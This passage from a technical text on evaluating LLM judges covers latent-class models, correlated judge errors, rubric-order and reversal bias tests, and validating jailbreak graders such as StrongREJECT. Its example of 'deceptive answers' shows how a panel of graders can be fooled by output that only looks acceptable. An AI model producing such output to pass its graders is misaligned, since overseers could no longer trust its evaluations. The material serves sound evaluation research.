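Here θ is the true rate, G is the chance that an acceptable answer would get this answer's verdicts, and B is the chance that an unacceptable answer would get them. Conditional independence lets us calculate G and B by multiplying the judges' separate chances. If judges 1 and 2 pass an answer and judge 3 fails it, the final rates give G = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 and B = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. With θ = 0.6, the probability that the answer is acceptable is 80%, as in the table.

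In the example, the first round gives judge 1 a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.66, and later rounds move these estimates towards 0.9 and 0.7. The algorithm gives judge 1 the most weight because the other two agree with it most often. When judges 2 and 3 pass an answer that judge 1 fails, a majority vote would pass it, but the algorithm estimates only a 53% chance that the answer is acceptable.

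With more grades, Dawid–Skene needs a full table of error rates for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, points out that a five-point scale gives 25 cells per judge, most of which stay nearly empty with a few hundred items. Ahn's alternative needs only five numbers per judge: a discrimination and four thresholds like those in the extended Rasch models. Ahn tested it with five LLM judges on the SummEval news summaries. With all 1,600 summaries, its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.556 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.555 for Dawid–Skene. With samples of 50 summaries, the correlation was 0.550 for Ahn's method and 0.529 for Dawid–Skene, which did about as well as a plain average of the judges' scores.

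These tests check only the ranking. Ahn's model fixes its scale by setting the average quality to zero, then converts the results back to ratings using the judges' scoring habits. If all five judges are generous, the converted ratings will be too high.

### Solving the three-judge case by hand

For three judges, Ameur and colleagues give equations that we can solve without an algorithm. The equations start from the covariance of each pair of judges, which is the share of answers that both pass minus the share we would expect both to pass if their verdicts were unrelated. Judges 1 and 2 both pass 46.8% of the answers. Their individual pass rates are 66% and 60%, so the expected share is 0.66 × 0.60, or 39.6%, and their covariance is 0.072. The covariance is 0.0576 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.048 for judges 2 and 3.

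Under conditional independence, the judges' verdicts are related only because each one responds to the truth. If J is a judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, and v = θ(1 − θ), then:

- covariance of judges 1 and 2 = v × J₁ × J₂
- covariance of judges 1 and 3 = v × J₁ × J₃
- covariance of judges 2 and 3 = v × J₂ × J₃

A fourth equation uses the third central moment, T. For each answer, we take each judge's verdict (1 or 0) minus that judge's pass rate and multiply the three differences. T is the average of these products, here −0.00576:

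T = v × (1 − 2θ) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

To solve for θ, we square T and divide by the product of the three covariances, which removes the J's:

T² / (0.072 × 0.0576 × 0.048) = (1 − 2θ)² / v = 0.1667

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, the equation becomes 1/v − 4 = 0.1667, and v is 0.24. A true rate θ of 0.4 or 0.6 gives that value. Because T is negative and the J's are positive, 1 − 2θ must be negative, so θ is 0.6.

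Dividing the covariances by 0.24 gives J₁J₂ = 0.3, J₁J₃ = 0.24 and J₂J₃ = 0.2. Then J₁² = 0.3 × 0.24 / 0.2 = 0.36, so J₁ is 0.6, J₂ is 0.5 and J₃ is 0.4. A judge's specificity is 1 − its pass rate + θ × J. For judge 1, this is 1 − 0.66 + 0.36 = 0.7, which makes its sensitivity 0.9.

The answer is exact only because the table contains expected counts. In a real sample, T is small and noisy. By the delta method, the estimate of the true rate from 1,000 answers would have a 95% margin of about 12 percentage points, even if the judges' errors were independent. The Rogan–Gladen correction had a similar margin with one judge and 200 human labels.

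### When the judges share errors

A worse set of answers could produce the same table. Suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 answers are acceptable, and another 100 look acceptable but aren't. If the judges respond to how an answer looks, they will grade those 100 as they grade acceptable answers, and the verdicts will be the same as before. Both methods will again give an estimate of 60%, although the true rate is now 50%. They will also put judge 1's specificity at 0.7, when it is actually 0.58, because judge 1 passes 90 of the 100 deceptive answers and 120 of the 400 obvious failures.

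The methods estimate the share of answers with whatever property makes the judges agree. The verdicts can't show whether that property is correctness.

With three judges, conditional independence is almost untestable, since seven numbers and seven unknowns leave nothing over for a check. Four judges allow one. If c₁₂ is the covariance of judges 1 and 2, and so on, then three products should be equal:

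c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

All three products equal v²J₁J₂J₃J₄. If judges 3 and 4 come from the same company and share extra errors, c₃₄ will be too large and the first product will differ from the other two. But four judges that all wrongly accepted the deceptive answers would pass this check. More elaborate models allow for dependence between judges, but Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy.

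An evaluator needs trusted labels to test directly whether judges get the same items wrong. Kohli (2026) ran this test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

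The errors of each pair of judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for correlated judges in the first section gives the panel of nine an effective size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the effective size above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%), while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Some pairs are hard for every judge, but allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the difference. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

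Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across Kohli's data sets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels.

Classifying sentence pairs differs from rubric grading, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge counts as wrong if it agrees with 45 people when 55 chose a different label. However, the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that evaluated web agents. The judges' errors were still related among tasks with the same outcome and similar length, but two of the judges used the same underlying model.

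Some methods deliberately pull judges towards their consensus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method reduced the spread between judges' ratings by up to 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human judgements by 24.7%, without any labels. This can remove the quirks of individual judges. But on the 100 deceptive answers the consensus is wrong, so these methods would pull a judge that recognised the deception towards the wrong grade.

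### Asking one judge ten times

Repeated verdicts from a single judge are even less independent than verdicts from a panel of different judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small and medium-sized open models check whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. In the subset where half of the answers were correct, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

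Latent-class models, such as Dawid and Skene's, treat this consistency as accuracy. If a judge passes a wrong answer ten times out of ten, a model that treats the ten verdicts as independent will classify the answer as right. Zhang and Martinez tried such a model in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42, and its 95% interval for the rate of false passes never contained the value calculated from human labels.

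An alternative model gives each answer its own probability of a pass. The judge passes some wrong answers 5% of the time and others 95%. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, so the number of passes in ten verdicts follows a beta-binomial distribution. The model needs only one extra parameter, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same answer. Estimating ρ together with the other parameters generally takes at least five verdicts per answer, compared with three when the verdicts are independent. If ρ is 1, every repeat verdict matches the first, so no number of repeats is enough.

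With this change, the 95% intervals for the true rate and for the rate of false passes contained the human-label values 90% of the time on the balanced data, a large improvement. But the statistical model still relies entirely on the assumed shape of the curves to distinguish wrong answers that nearly always pass from right ones. The results were good when the judge's J was high. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest judge model, passed 79% of the incorrect answers under one prompt and had a J of only 0.09. In cases like that, adding some human labels improved the estimate of the overall rate but not the classification of individual answers. The judges also had a reference answer, which graders of open-ended work often lack.

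### Reporting a range

If the judges may not be independent, an evaluator can allow for a limited amount of dependence and report the range of true rates that fit the judges' grades. Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges with a shared source of error and a true rate of 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. They then allowed the observed covariances and T to differ from their predicted values. Allowing half the actual difference gave a range of 45.7% to 54.7%, and allowing the full difference gave 41.3% to 59.7%.

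In a simulation, the researchers know how large the dependence is, but in practice a limit on it can't come from the same three judges' verdicts, as the deceptive answers illustrate. Ameur and colleagues say it has to come from human-graded items, tests on deliberately altered items, or a range that the evaluator fixes in advance. As they increased the dependence, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while an audit of a random 10% of the work stayed within 1 point. They therefore recommend audits as the default and use the panel to check how much the result depends on its assumptions.

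Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider judges whose errors may be related in any way at all. Without further information, we can learn nothing about the true rate from these judges' verdicts. Good and bad answers might produce the same mix of verdicts, in which case the table of 1,000 answers would be consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100%. Assuming that good answers get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also prove that any method that always reports an interval and guarantees 95% coverage under these conditions must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

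The range narrows if human-graded items show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. For a judge that passes a share p of the work:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ p / a

Judge 1 passes 66% of the answers. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, the true rate must be between 51% and 73%. The same formula gives 43% to 75% for judge 2 and 40% to 80% for judge 3. The true rate must lie in all three ranges, but here the two weaker judges don't narrow the range, because judge 1's range is inside both of theirs. A linear program that uses the full pattern of verdicts can sometimes narrow it further.

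The evaluator can also use human grades to check how often unanimous verdicts are right, and use the result to bound the true pass rate. Suppose at least 90% of unanimous passes and at least 90% of unanimous fails are right. In the table, the three judges unanimously pass 36% of the answers and unanimously fail 12%. The true pass rate is then at least 0.9 × 36% ≈ 32% and at most 100% − 0.9 × 12% ≈ 89%.

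Recording which judges agreed, and not just how many, is useful because two passes from reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones, and a vote count treats them the same. When Chen and colleagues used three LLMs to label toxic text, calibrating each model separately gave a range about half as wide as calibrating the vote count.

All of these ranges depend on human grades, because a and b have to be estimated from those grades. The estimates also have to hold for the new work, an assumption that failed on the Remote Labor Index.

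### Rankings without reference grades

Many evaluators need only to rank systems, which takes less information than estimating each system's true score. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail grades, one judge's pass rates rank the systems correctly if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. This follows from the equation in the first section, where the judged pass rate increases linearly with the true pass rate. If judges may treat their own answers differently, at least two judges and four systems are still enough to identify the ranking.

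With three or more grades, the guarantee disappears. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's scores | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2.00 |
| System B, judge's scores | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1.90 |
| System A, if the judge is harsh on middling work | 40 | 15 | 45 | 2.05 |
| System B, if the judge is harsh on middling work | 5 | 75 | 20 | 2.15 |

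If the judge makes no errors, system A is better. But the judge may give a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2, whichever system wrote them. In that case, the answers deserve the grades in the last two rows, and system B is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which system is better.

Not every ranking on a longer scale is doubtful. Vossler and colleagues vary their assumptions about the judges and check whether the order changes. The order was stable on some data sets, such as the science questions in GPQA, and unstable on others, such as the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. They would call a ranking robust if it stays the same under these changes, but they wouldn't call it proven.

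Comparisons between pairs of answers have a similar problem. Evaluators often try to remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers by including it in a statistical model:

log-odds of preferring answer A = quality of A − quality of B + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B) + position effect

The coefficient c is supposed to measure the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine it. If every elaborate answer were one unit better and c were one unit lower, the predicted preferences would be the same. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The position effect is easier to measure, because the evaluator can swap the order of the same two answers.

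As with graders that favour certain models, a prior will still produce a value for c. Using one amounts to assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones, and that any difference in their results is bias. Xu and colleagues tested the correction on sets of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, with elaboration added regardless of correctness, so the assumption was true by design. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking found half of the five best answers, and the corrected one found 82%. For the strongest judges, which had little of this bias, the correction made no difference.

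When better answers also tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes real quality. In the experiments, it started to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaborateness passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on at least ten anchors of trusted quality before using it. Another solution is to write a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality by construction, so the judge's preference between them measures the bias.

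### Continuous scores: regression without truth

Researchers in medical imaging often compare several methods of measuring the same thing, such as the amount of a radioactive tracer in an organ, when nobody knows the true value. In 2002, John Hoppin and colleagues proposed regression without truth for this problem. It uses the straight-line model from the first section, with a slope, an offset and noise for each measurement method.

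Suppose three judges, A, B and C, score the same essays and their noise is independent. The covariance of A and B is then slope of A × slope of B × variance of true quality, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. We can therefore calculate how much of A's variance comes from real differences in quality:

part of A's variance due to quality = cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C)

Whatever remains of A's variance is noise. With covariances of 80 for A and B, 50 for A and C, and 40 for B and C, the results are:

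| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 164 | 80 | 50 |
| Part due to quality | 100 | 64 | 25 |
| Part due to noise | 64 | 16 | 25 |
| Noise relative to slope | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The last row is the square root of noise divided by quality. Judge C's scores contain less noise than judge A's, but C also gives good and bad essays more similar scores. If we stretched C's scores to match A's scale, their noise would grow too, and C would be less precise than A. The true ratio of noise to slope is the last row multiplied by the standard deviation of true quality. We don't know that standard deviation, but it is the same for all three judges, so the order from most to least precise is B, A, C.

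The offsets are still not identified, so we need either items of known value or an assumption about the true values. In *A no-gold-standard technique to objectively evaluate quantitative imaging methods using patient data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) assume that the true values follow a beta distribution from 0 to 1, which fixes the scale only because they chose its endpoints.

*NGSE-Corr* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that allows the methods' noise to be correlated, since they all process the same scan. With three methods, the variances and covariances give six numbers, but there are now nine unknowns even if we set the variance of the true values to 1. The missing information has to come from the shape of the distributions. The technique assumes that noise is normally distributed and that true values follow a beta distribution. If the true values were normally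 distributed too, we could not separate shared noise from real differences using the measurements alone.

Liu and colleagues tested this version on simulated patients with prostate cancer, using three methods of measuring the uptake of radium-223. With 50 patients, it identified the most precise method in 95% of the simulated trials and ranked all three correctly in 91%. With 200 patients, it ranked them correctly in every trial.

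Two follow-up studies are closer to what a grader of AI work might need. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements*, added items of known value. The basic model with three methods has about 13 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from a small sample. With ten known items and ten unknown ones, the extended model identified the most precise of three simulated methods almost every time. The methods were easy to tell apart, though, because the best one's ratio of noise to slope was about half the runner-up's.

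Liu and Jha (2026), in *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods using reference standards vs. regression-without-truth-based technique*, compared regression without truth with the usual practice of treating an imperfect measurement as the truth. The imperfect measurement gave better rankings when its noise was small, and regression without truth did better when the noise was large. Both follow-up studies used artificial data that satisfied all of the model's assumptions.

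The applications of the method that Liu and Jha list are all in medical imaging, such as measuring heart function and tumour volume. Ahn's model is the nearest equivalent for LLM judges because it also estimates how strongly each judge responds to quality, but it treats the judges' errors as independent.

Rubric scores would be harder to handle than scans. The physics of a scanner often makes a straight line a reasonable approximation, but there is no similar reason to assume one for an LLM judge, which may be generous with middling work and strict with the best work. Many rubrics also have only a few possible scores, so the noise can't follow a normal distribution very closely. Known items, such as the intermediate anchors suggested for the German law cases, seem the most useful thing to borrow, because they would fix the offsets as well as improve the ranking.

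## Reordered and reversed rubrics: finding bias without reference grades

The label-free methods in the last section fail when judges share their errors. But an evaluator can find some biases in a single judge without reference grades. The evaluator changes something that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the order in which the rubric lists its scores, and has the judge grade the same work again. If the scores consistently rise or fall, the judge is biased.

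The evaluator doesn't need the true grade because it cancels out. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 100. It adds 10 points when the rubric lists the top grade first and 4 points when the rubric lists it last. For any answer, the difference between the two scores is:

(quality + 10) − (quality + 4) = 6

The test reveals the 6 points that depend on the order, but not the 4 points the judge adds in either order. Averaging the two scores removes the influence of the order but leaves every answer 7 points too high.

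### The order of the scores

A rubric with five possible scores gives the judge a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. An evaluator can cancel the effect between two options by swapping them. For five scores, they used a method they call balanced permutation, which puts the scores in ten orders. These are the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reverse, so each score appears exactly twice in each position.

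A smaller invented example has three scores and three orders. The judge picks the first score on the list 30% of the time, whatever the answer is like, and otherwise picks the right one. These are its average scores:

| Order of scores in the rubric | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
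| Average | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The order changes each answer's score by up to 0.6 points, and averaging removes that effect. But only the middle answer then has the right score. The judge's arbitrary picks have pulled the other two towards the middle, which corresponds to a slope of 0.7 in the straight-line model from the first section. Adding more orders or runs would not correct this pull.

To detect the bias, the evaluator counts how often the judge picks each position. With balanced orders and five scores, a judge with no position bias picks each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers are. On the news summaries, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured the last position, picking it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. The larger gpt-oss-120b stayed close to 20%. All the judges had the same prompts,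 so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

Xu and colleagues then compared the averages over ten orders with ten runs of the usual order. The averages over ten orders correlated detectably better with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset and never detectably worse, though the largest gain in correlation was only 0.083. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten.

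The effect on which answer came out best was larger. In the three datasets with four competing answers per prompt, the winner under the usual order differed from the winner under the average over ten orders on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties, because a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores, while an average over ten orders gives fractions.

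Rewriting the prompt reduced the bias less than reordering the options did. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options weakened the bias by only 1%, while showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third. Five of the six judges had a stronger position bias with two options than with five, so shortening the scale is not a solution.

### Reversing the numbers

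Another test keeps the descriptions but reverses the numbers, so that 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor". The evaluator subtracts each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. A judge that follows the descriptions will give the same grade both ways, but one that is biased toward the number 4 will grade the same answer as good on the original scale and poor on the reversed one.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test on seven judges and five benchmarks. Their main contribution is to compare each judge with itself. They ran the usual rubric twice to see how often the judge repeated its own score, then subtracted the share of scores that stayed the same after reversal. The difference, which we can call the reversal deficit, is the disagreement that reversal adds to the judge's ordinary inconsistency. These are the results for four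 of the judges on SummEval, the collection of news summaries:

| Judge | Same score when rerun | Same score when reversed | Reversal deficit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

GPT-5.4 changes 14% of its scores even when the prompt stays the same, so reversing the scale makes little difference to it. Gemma 4 almost always gives the same score when the prompt is repeated, so reversal accounts for most of its changes. The middle column alone would make the two models look equally good.

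The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and 25 showed statistically clear evidence of a sizeable effect. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest when they checked whether a summary agreed with its article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something definite to check, but they note exceptions. Safety criteria were among the most affected, even though they were fairly explicit.

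The deficit counts how many scores changed, not whether they rose or fell. An evaluator can find the direction by comparing the average scores from the two scales. Suppose a judge's preference for high numbers adds 0.4 points to the number it gives, and the judge is also 0.5 points too generous whichever way the scale runs. An answer worth 3 gets 3.9 on the usual scale. On the reversed scale, high numbers mean poor work, so the same preference lowers the converted score, and the answer gets 3.1. Averaging the two scores gives 3.5, which removes the effect of the preference for high numbers but keeps all of the generosity.

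Even the pull cancels only if it is equally strong on both scales, which is not guaranteed. Averaging both directions usually agreed with human grades better than a single run did, but a fair comparison is with two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made that comparison in 20 settings and found none where mixing directions clearly beat both two runs on the usual scale and two on the reversed scale. On one benchmark, mixing raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over two usual runs but by only 0.2 over two reversed ones.

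### Letters, Roman numerals and random numbers

The labels for the scores can also be letters or Roman numerals. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested both with five judges on four benchmarks. With these labels, GPT-4o changed between 16% and 23% of its scores, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B changed between 28% and 40%. Listing the rubric's scores from 5 down to 1 changed up to 46% of the scores Qwen3 8B gave.

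These figures probably overstate the effect of the labels, because the study has no repeat runs to show how many scores would have changed anyway. It set the judges' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but when Kim and colleagues reran their judges at the same setting, between 2% and 36% of the scores changed. A changed score also isn't necessarily a worse one. Roman numerals often slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation with the reference scores and mostly lowered Qwen3 8B's. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional labels, but an evaluator can't tell which labels are best for a particular judge without some reference grades.

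A different approach is to measure the model's liking for certain numbers directly. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the model for a random whole number within the range of the scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities that it gives to each number. A model with no preference would give each number on a five-point scale a probability of 20%. The method then adjusts the probabilities when the model grades real work:

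corrected probability ∝ judge's probability × (uniform probability / random-number probability)^λ

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the random-number prompts give 5 a probability of 40% and the other four numbers 15% each. When grading an answer, the judge gives a 4 with probability 45% and a 5 with probability 55%, for an average of 4.55. With λ at 1, the weight of the 4 is 0.45 × 0.20 / 0.15 = 0.6, and that of the 5 is 0.55 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.275. After rescaling, the probabilities are 69% and 31%, and the average falls to 4.31.

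With λ at 0.5, the average would be 4.43, so the choice of λ matters. Asato and colleagues choose λ using items that people have scored, which means the method still needs reference grades. They tested the method on five small open models. The better version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number. It raised the average rank correlation with human scores for news summaries from 0.34 to 0.38 and halved the mean squared error.

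The correction did little for ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were, raising the correlation only from 0.130 to 0.138. Most of the models gave far too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but they showed little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The numbers a model tends to pick at random are evidently not always the scores it overuses as a judge, and the mismatch could be detected only by comparison with human scores.

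### Grading criteria together or one at a time

Sending a judge the whole list of criteria at once takes less compute than asking about each one separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches. If the criteria don't affect one another, each should get the same verdict either way. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts in a conversation matched only 36% of the time.

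The two figures are consistent because a single changed verdict breaks the match. If each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only 30% of the time. The models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when rerun, so random variation is not the cause of the changes. However, the 36% appears to come from only 50 test conversations, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

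The changes were larger when the prompt listed more criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt and 0.36 with eight. In one example from another benchmark, a smaller Qwen model graded the factual support for an answer about business ethics. It gave 3 out of 5 when this was the only criterion in the prompt, commenting that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. It gave 2 when the prompt included two other criteria, commenting that the answer offered no evidence.

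The order of the criteria also affects scores. When Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria within a prompt, 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion showed a significant effect. The largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Using a separate call for each criterion avoids both problems, if evaluators can afford the extra calls. Separate calls also reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay study.

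Grading criteria separately is not necessarily more accurate than grading them together. Before any retraining, Qwen3 8B's verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 77% of the time when it graded the criteria together and 73% when it graded them separately. The researchers then trained the model to make its joint verdicts match its separate ones. The share of conversations where all the joint and separate verdicts matched rose from 22% to 34%, but the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73%. These differences are small, GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, and the training did not reduce agreement for the three other models. Still, a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The researchers say that related criteria may sometimes give the judge useful context.

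### Generous scores without a reference answer

Judges often grade open-ended work without a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges rated each answer on its own, on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8, but strong judges such as Qwen2.5 70B also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

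When scores cluster like this, a judge often gives two answers the same score. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and scored the rejected answer higher in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1% but raised the share of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher to 11.7%.

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the judges are too generous because most answers look good in isolation. That is plausible, but their data can't prove it. A preference shows only which answer is better, so a rejected answer may still deserve a 7. The ties do establish that the scores have poor resolution, meaning they often fail to distinguish better work from worse.

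One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9, the score is 8.4. This and related methods raised the average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. They break ties, but if a judge is too generous, the average will still be too generous.

Li and colleagues added a reference answer with a score of 5 to the rubric prompt, giving the judge something to compare with. This changed between 35% and 49% of scores, more than most changes of label or order did. Agreement with human scores usually improved. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.55 to 0.63, though taking a majority vote over three runs also contributed to the increase.

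When the prompt included a reference answer worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the new answer the same score as the reference. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only full-mark references.

Even a perfect reference answer can mislead a judge if the task has many good answers. An essay or a piece of advice can differ almost entirely from the reference and be just as good. A judge that looks for similarity will still mark it down, much as SWE-bench's narrower tests reject working code that uses a different function name. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their judges not to deduct points for valid alternatives. An evaluator could check whether such an instruction works by grading the same answers against two different but equally good references.

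### Bad judges that pass

Kim and colleagues suggest using their reversal test to choose a judge when an evaluator has the resources to grade in only one direction. The test needs no human grades, so screening many candidates takes little effort. They claim only that it finds judges whose scores depend little on how the scale is numbered, not that it removes the bias or that those judges are accurate. They present it as a supplement to comparisons with human grades.

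A useless judge can have a deficit of zero. A judge that picks one of five scores at random repeats its own score 20% of the time, and reversing the scale doesn't change that, so its deficit is zero. A judge that gives every answer a 3 also has a deficit of zero, because a 3 on the reversed scale converts back to a 3. An evaluator should therefore also check how often the judge repeats itself and how widely its scores are spread.

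A good result on one test is also weak evidence about other biases. In Xu and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b had almost no preference for any position in the list of scores, but changing the order of the criteria moved its average score on one criterion by as much as 0.54 points.

Making a judge respond less to a surface feature can also make it respond less to quality, especially when the two are correlated. The judge that gives only 3s is an extreme case, and the correction for elaborate answers in the last section did harm for the same reason. If an evaluator measures only how stable the scores are, a judge that has become worse at telling good answers from bad will appear to have improved.

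Deliberately damaged answers, like the intermediate anchors suggested for the German law cases, can reveal this loss. A judge that gives every answer a 3 would fail this test because it would not lower the score when the evaluator reversed an answer's conclusion.

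## Safety verdicts: validating judges of harmful output

Much AI safety research relies on judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful. Developers use them to test whether a model withstands jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safety training, and the results can influence whether a company releases the model. Safety judges have the same faults as other judges, and they are also harder to calibrate, because what counts as harmful depends on a policy and because harmful outputs can be very rare.

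### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Early evaluations often counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many of these supposed successes produced vague, incoherent or useless answers. When they tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the answers generally contained nothing an attacker could use.

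Their own grader, StrongREJECT, is an LLM with a three-part rubric. It decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that isn't a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does any other answer with the lowest rating for both.

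To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from "least jailbroken" to "fully jailbroken" and treated the median rating as the truth. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive average error means the grader overstated harm.

| Grader | Average error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error where people saw some harm |
|---|---|---|---|
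| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |

The average error of StrongREJECT's rubric grader is close to zero partly because it scores harmless responses too high and the others too low. Responses that people considered completely harmless got an average score of 0.039, which is also the grader's mean absolute error on them. Its mean absolute error was 0.196 on the other responses and 0.077 overall, so about 76% of the responses must have been harmless. For the average error to be only +0.012, the grader must have scored the other 24% about 0.07 too low. The fine-tuned model scored them about 0.2 too low. On a collection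 with a larger share of harmful responses, both graders would look lenient.

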